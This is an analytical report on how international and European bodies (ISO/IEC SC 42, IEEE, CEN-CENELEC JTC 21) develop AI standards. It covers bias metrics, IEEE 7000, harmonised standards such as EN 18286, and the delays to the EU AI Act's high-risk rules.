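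Singapore proposed part 8, on systems that take a written prompt and return text. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* says part 8 focuses on benchmarking and red teaming. SC 42's 2025 business plan had reserved part 8 for machine learning systems that continue to learn, a project at least five years away, but generative AI evidently seemed more urgent.

The project also brings JWG 2 back into quality assessment, which WG 3 had kept. Part 8 covers quality assessment, "which encompasses safety", according to ISO, and WG 3's TS 25058 also covers the evaluation of quality. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 confirmed in 2025 that JWG 2's scope had "expanded beyond testing", but did not give the new limits. The scope of part 8 cites the red teaming document and a standard on evaluating language systems as foundations, but does not mention 25059. Unless the drafters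 connect part 8 to 25059, a chatbot developer could end up with different quality terms from WG 3 and JWG 2.

Some countries also have to coordinate this work at home. Germany's committee on AI trustworthiness follows JWG 2, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/JWG 2*, so it still covers testing, which has moved out of WG 3. DIN assigns the quality model, which stayed in WG 3, to its committee on AI applications.

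### IEEE works without national delegations

Voters in IEEE standards projects are individuals or organisations such as companies, depending on the project, rather than countries. Approval normally requires responses from at least 75% of the ballot group and support from at least 75% of those voting yes or no. IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* lists members' affiliations, such as Alibaba, Huawei and "Self".

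This lets a specialist take part without going through a national body, but it does not ensure that a country's regulators, consumers and smaller companies have agreed on a position. The two systems are not entirely separate. IEEE's list includes Xiaoqi Cao and Frederic Andres, and people with the same names have edited a WG 3 specification and represented SC 42 in JTC 1's vocabulary work. If they are the same people, they can share knowledge between the organisations without a formal exchange.

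SC 42 did not list IEEE among its outside liaisons in December 2020. By June 2026, IEEE held category A liaison status, according to ISO. IEEE's link with SC 7 is much older. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 7's *SC 7 Business Plan 2025-2026* (2025) describes the IEEE Computer Society as a traditional liaison partner and SC 42 as one of the new ones. IEEE's name is on the 29119 testing series, but not on the 42119 document that applies the series to AI.

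### IEEE 7000, from values to requirements

IEEE's main standard on ethics in design, IEEE 7000-2021, also reached ISO and IEC through SC 7. It sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns while engineers design a system. In 2022 it became ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, part of SC 7's series on managing the life cycle of systems and software. The standard fit SC 7's work because it describes an engineering process and applies to any system, with or without AI.

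Suppose a company is designing a system that detects falls in a care home. Under IEEE 7000, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The team describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. Residents and nurses are obvious, but visitors will also pass the sensors.
2. With these people, the team identifies the values at stake and ranks them. It asks about benefits and harms, about the effect on people's character and about duties, which correspond to three traditions in ethics: utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. Safety, privacy and dignity might come first.
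3. The team turns the values into ethical requirements, then into technical ones. Privacy might become "no recognisable image of a resident leaves the room", and then a limit on what the sensor can record.
4. Engineers assess the risk that the design will fail these requirements and choose ways to reduce it. They might replace the video camera with a sensor that measures only distance.
5. Throughout the project, the team records its decisions and explains to the people affected how it has dealt with their concerns.

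The main advantage of this process is that an outsider can trace a technical choice back to a value and ask who gave that value priority. But the standard does not specify which values should take priority, so two companies could both follow it, rank safety and privacy differently, and build systems that residents would judge very differently.

### Where IEEE and WG 3 overlap

| Subject | IEEE document | WG 3 document | Relation |
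|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 7001 | ISO/IEC 12792 | Complement each other |
| Measuring bias | 7003 | TR 24027 | Complement each other |
| Treating bias | 7003 | TS 12791 | Partly duplicate each other |
| Privacy | 7002 | None | SC 27's 27091 is the nearest equivalent |
| Ethics, overview | 7000 | TR 24368 | Complement each other |
| Ethics, guidance | 7000 | TS 22443 | Likely to overlap |

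ISO/IEC 12792 is a transparency taxonomy that classifies the information people may need about an AI system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. IEEE 7001 grades transparency from level 0 to level 5 for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users of a care robot, a low level might require a clear description of its normal behaviour, and a higher level might require the robot to explain on request what it has just done. A manufacturer could use 12792 to decide what to document and 7001 to set a target for each group.

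Bias needs a closer comparison. WG 3's TR 24027 describes how bias arises from human thinking, data and engineering decisions, and how to measure it. Two of its measures show why the choice matters. Let *Ŷ* = 1 mean that a hiring model selects an applicant, *Y* = 1 that the applicant is qualified, and *A* the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

*P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)*

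Equality of opportunity requires equal selection rates among qualified applicants:

*P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)*

If 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 25 of 100 in the other, a model that selects exactly the qualified applicants meets the second condition but not the first. The report helps developers measure both conditions, but someone has to decide which one matters for the job.

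IEEE 7003 helps with that decision. Developers following it identify the people affected, examine whether the data represents them, assess the risks and keep a "bias profile" of their choices throughout the life cycle. WG 3's TS 12791, published in October 2024, covers the treatment of bias in more detail, including methods such as rebalancing training data or adjusting decision thresholds. It applies only to classification (assigning categories) and regression (predicting numbers). Both documents cover managing bias over the life cycle, so a company using both should keep one set of records for that work. SC 42 arranged the second ballot on TS 12791 with JTC 21, and Filip recorded 28 votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions.

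IEEE 7002 sets requirements for a process to manage personal data when engineers develop any product or service, not only AI. SC 27's ISO/IEC 27091 covers the privacy risks that come from AI models, so a developer could use IEEE 7002 for the general process and 27091 for those risks.

SC 42's mandate on ethics dates from 2018, when ISO's Technical Management Board approved adding societal concerns to the committee's programme. WG 3's first document on ethics, TR 24368, surveys ethical theories, principles and practices without recommending a particular set of values. It explains the same three traditions that a team using IEEE 7000 draws on in the second step. An engineer could read the report to understand the ethical questions and use the IEEE process to answer them for a particular product.

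WG 3 then began TS 22443, which gives guidance on addressing societal and ethical concerns and so is closer to IEEE's work. In October 2024 the draft was about to go to SC 42's members for comment, and publication was planned for July 2025. SC 42 also agreed that October to ballot a proposed template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained. IEEE 7000 already requires a record of values and the decisions based on them, so a WG 3 template would be most useful if companies could fill it in from that record.

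The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, compared IEEE's standards with the draft AI Act in 2023. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the final law of 2024 and the published version of IEEE 7003.

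## European standards for the AI Act: CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, with Danish Standards as its secretariat. JTC 21's WG 3, on engineering, is unrelated to SC 42's WG 3.

SC 27, SC 7 and the other committees offer SC 42 technical knowledge, while JTC 21's work is tied to a law, the EU's AI Act. The Act sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that turn those duties into technical requirements. The request covers ten areas, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

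### What a harmonised standard does

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities then have to disprove conformity.

If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a harmonised standard on logging, an inspector who finds its logs inadequate has to show that they fall short of the Act. If the company follows an ordinary ISO/IEC standard instead, it has to show that its logs are good enough.

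The presumption extends only to the articles that the standard covers, so each harmonised standard needs an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the law. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and do not draft. In November 2025 they confirmed that the Commission would assess every requested draft before its public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission reviews each standard again after publication, before deciding whether to cite it.

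These checks exclude much of what WG 3 has written. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. An auditor can check whether a system records the time and model version for every ranking, but not whether a company "considered" logging important events. Five of the ten WG 3 publications that Filip listed in October 2024 were Technical Reports, which cannot set requirements, and two more were guidance, judging by their titles. Filip named the need for verifiable requirements that regulators could use as one of the group's key issues.

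### Routes under the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

The Vienna Agreement links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement links IEC with CENELEC. Both are meant to save experts from writing the same standard twice. JTC 21 can write a separate European standard when no international text fits.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who votes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a finished text | SC 42 | Members of CEN and CENELEC, after ISO and IEC have published | ISO/IEC 42001 |
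| Joint development, ISO/IEC lead | SC 42, with comments from JTC 21 | Both sides, in parallel | ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Joint development, European lead | JTC 21, with comments from SC 42 | Both sides, in parallel | None among the projects described here |
| Separate European standard | JTC 21 | Members of CEN and CENELEC | EN 18286 |

In a parallel ballot, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC members vote on the same draft at the same time, and each organization counts its own votes. Germany and France vote in both ballots. The United States, China and India vote only in the ISO/IEC ballot, so when ISO/IEC leads the work, they have a say in a text that may later have legal effect in the EU. Japan and Canada sent observers to JTC 21's plenary in November 2025, but observers cannot vote there.

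Members of CEN and CENELEC must publish every European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, whereas ISO and IEC members do not have to adopt international standards nationally.

For ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, CEN and CENELEC chose the simplest approach, which was to propose adopting the international standard. Their enquiry ran from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. BSI now calls its edition BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, so CEN and CENELEC evidently adopted it.

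### Four joint projects

SC 42 extended the project for TS 12791, WG 3's specification on bias, to 36 months to make room for a parallel ballot with JTC 21. The joint ballot gave Europe a common technical reference, but JTC 21 is writing its own bias standard for the Act, with requirements for assessing and treating bias.

WG 3 had been drafting ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, in ISO's online tool, but the tool could not handle parallel balloting with CEN, so the project stopped using it. SC 42 had aimed to publish the standard in February 2025. In November ETUC described it as ready but held up by "important administrative delays", and it was published shortly afterwards. Filip attributed about two months of the delay to administrative problems with the committee draft.

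ISO/IEC 25029 covers AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. A shopping app might, for instance, learn when a customer is most likely to buy on impulse. JTC 21 started the project and then handed the lead to ISO, with WG 3 responsible for the draft. Staff had to move the text manually between the two organisations' drafting tools, and JTC 21 had supplied the wrong information about the editor. An acting editor ran the first international meetings, where experts agreed on major changes.

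SC 42 had planned to finish 25029 in 18 months. In October 2024 it extended the schedule to 36 months and set a publication date of 20 April 2027, so JTC 21's head start saved little time. WG 3 also removed self-assessment and third-party audits from the scope, because ISO standards are supposed to stay neutral about who checks conformity. The AI Act does specify who checks it, and JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on conformity assessment.

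The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, belongs to SC 42's WG 1, which handles foundational standards. It describes what an AI system should be able to log and provides a common model for that information. ISO registered the enquiry draft on 17 September 2025, but the ballot did not open until November, after a translation period. The editor, Adam Leon Smith, noted that a European draft on quality management had overtaken the logging standard. Smith pointed out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the logging text had already reached consensus and was waiting for its ballot to start.

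### Ad hoc group 7

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 used its ad hoc group 7 to screen JTC 21's projects. In October 2024, SC 42 asked the group to review its own future before the April 2025 plenary. The group could change how it worked, update its template, or disband and let SC 42 put the questions directly to national bodies in internal ballots.

Direct ballots would give every country a say at once, but a small group can look for overlaps and talk to JTC 21 before a vote, which is useful if a project might change hands, as 25029 did. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's business plan of September 2025 mentions ad hoc groups for work with JTC 21 but does not give the result of the review, so it is unclear whether group 7 continued. The same plan lists the applicability of the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements as a challenge from the previous year. SC 42 responded that cooperation continued on many projects while its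 leaders kept discussing the question with ISO, IEC and JTC 1.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. Article 17 of the AI Act also requires a management system, but one designed to ensure that high-risk products comply with the Act. The Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of 42001 did not match those of the Act and asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

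| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17, which EN 18286 supports |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | The organisation considers legal requirements when it defines its management system | The provider needs a written compliance strategy, covering conformity assessment and changes to the product |
| Risk | The organisation sets its own risk criteria and also assesses effects on people and society | The provider must run the Act's risk management system, which covers health, safety and fundamental rights |
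| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls and may omit some if it explains why | Every listed element is compulsory, in proportion to the provider's size |
| Testing | The organisation defines how it will verify and validate its systems | The provider must test before, during and after development, and specify how often |
| After sale | The organisation monitors its systems and plans how to tell users about incidents | The provider must monitor products on the market and report serious incidents to authorities |
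| Responsibility | The organisation assigns roles | The provider must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff |

The two overlap most on responsibilities and least on dealings with authorities. DIN's edition of the draft has an early clause on identifying regulatory requirements, before the clause on the management system's scope. The company with the recruitment software could reuse its 42001 roles and test records but would have to add a procedure for reporting serious incidents to regulators. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* refers companies that already use 42001 to a mapping between their existing system and the Act.

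JTC 21's working group agreed unanimously on the draft quality management standard on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported its approval in June, and CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by the end of July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

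EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, and following it creates no presumption that a recruitment model is accurate or that its training data is good enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says, "This standard changes everything."

### Risk, trustworthiness and cybersecurity

WG 3's ISO/IEC 23894 gives organisations guidance on managing AI risk. The JRC found that ISO/IEC work took a "very different approach" from the Act to what counts as a risk. Suppose a company's recruitment software unfairly rejects a few older applicants, who never find out why. The risk to the company's objectives may be small, since nobody sues and customers stay satisfied, but the harm to those applicants is serious. A European standard has to start from that harm, and the JRC expected it to require providers to test whether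 their safeguards work.

JTC 21 found the risk management draft difficult to write. In December 2025 its experts were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft, and had not decided which organisations it applied to. To save time, they had set aside material for a catalogue of risks, which they planned to return to in 2026.

The trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, is the European document closest to WG 3's programme. Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covers accuracy and robustness. In the JRC's view, WG 3's transparency taxonomy could provide a "solid foundation" for part 1 if it covered risks to individuals and society. JTC 21 would then add rules on what providers must disclose and to whom.

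Human oversight needs more new material, because WG 3's ISO/IEC 42105 is a guidance document. The JRC wanted requirements for choosing oversight measures, putting them in place and testing them with people where necessary. For the recruitment software, testing might mean checking whether recruiters notice and override a bad ranking. For robustness, JTC 21 could build on WG 3's 24029 series for neural networks, but that series does not cover every kind of high-risk system. JTC 21 planned to open the enquiries on both parts in January and February 2026.

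A European draft, like an international one, can fall short of the Act. The Commission reviewed JTC 21's cybersecurity draft in late 2025 and listed the improvements it would need to support a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. SC 27's ISO/IEC 27090 could help describe threats such as data poisoning, but JRC wanted a European standard to also require a security risk assessment, a plan to reduce the risks, and tests of whether the plan works.

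### One text or two?

The main argument for international standards is cost. A company that sells the same software in Tokyo, Toronto and Paris would rather maintain one management system and pay for one audit. Separate texts can also diverge when committees revise them at different times, as happened with WG 3's quality model and SC 7's standards. The Commission accepts the general principle, saying that European standardisation relies "preferably on international standards".

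Those who favour separate standards argue that a company can manage AI well for its own purposes and still harm people. The JRC mainly criticised the international work because it tended to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. On this view, a certificate based on an organisation's own risk criteria should not shift the burden of proof to a regulator.

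The second argument is convincing for risk and quality management, where nearly every requirement is affected by whose interests count, but weaker for logging and transparency. A timestamp means the same thing in a Japanese log as in a French one, and a European standard can refer to an international format while setting its own rules on what providers must record. The JRC itself suggested that European standards could refer to relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. If the requirements were separate but shared technical references, companies would have some extra work in Europe, but much less than with two unrelated systems.

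### Speeding up the work

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission extended it to August 2026. In *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation to national officials, Danish Standards attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the many experts new to drafting standards. Commission representatives blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

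On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC jointly suspended new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. In mid-October the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the final Formal Vote if the enquiry result was positive.

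Some JTC 21 experts objected, and the committee's chair prepared a plan to address their concerns. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. The working groups would still see each draft and comment on it, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

That defence justifies the drafting group better than it justifies skipping the Formal Vote. If CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. Even if a consumer group pointed out a serious gap during the enquiry, providers could still rely on the uncorrected text until then. EN 18286 seems to have avoided this problem, since iTeh's catalogue records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

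JTC 21 is fairly open for a technical committee. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 plenary, along with organisations representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and children's rights. ANEC, the European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But attendance takes time and expertise that small organisations often lack, and drafts are confidential until the enquiry, so outsiders cannot easily follow who asked for a change or why.

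The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in summer 2025 into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the development of the AI standards. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

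### The AI Act timetable

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products that already needed outside checks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other support tools were ready. The European Parliament and Council then postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

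| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists missing standards as one reason for the delay. As of its 21 October 2026 update, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the risk, trustworthiness and cybersecurity standards were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI models, for which it relies on a code of practice that gives no presumption of conformity.

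In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to the standards system itself, including clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and wider use of outside technical specifications (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It wants to let other standards organisations contribute and to clarify when it can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready. The Commission aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

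Even four years would be too slow for the first AI Act deadline. The Commission cited EN 18286 a year after its draft was agreed. At that pace, JTC 21 would have to agree on the remaining drafts by December 2026 for the Commission to cite them before the hiring rules apply, and companies would still have no time to adapt between the citation and the rules taking effect.
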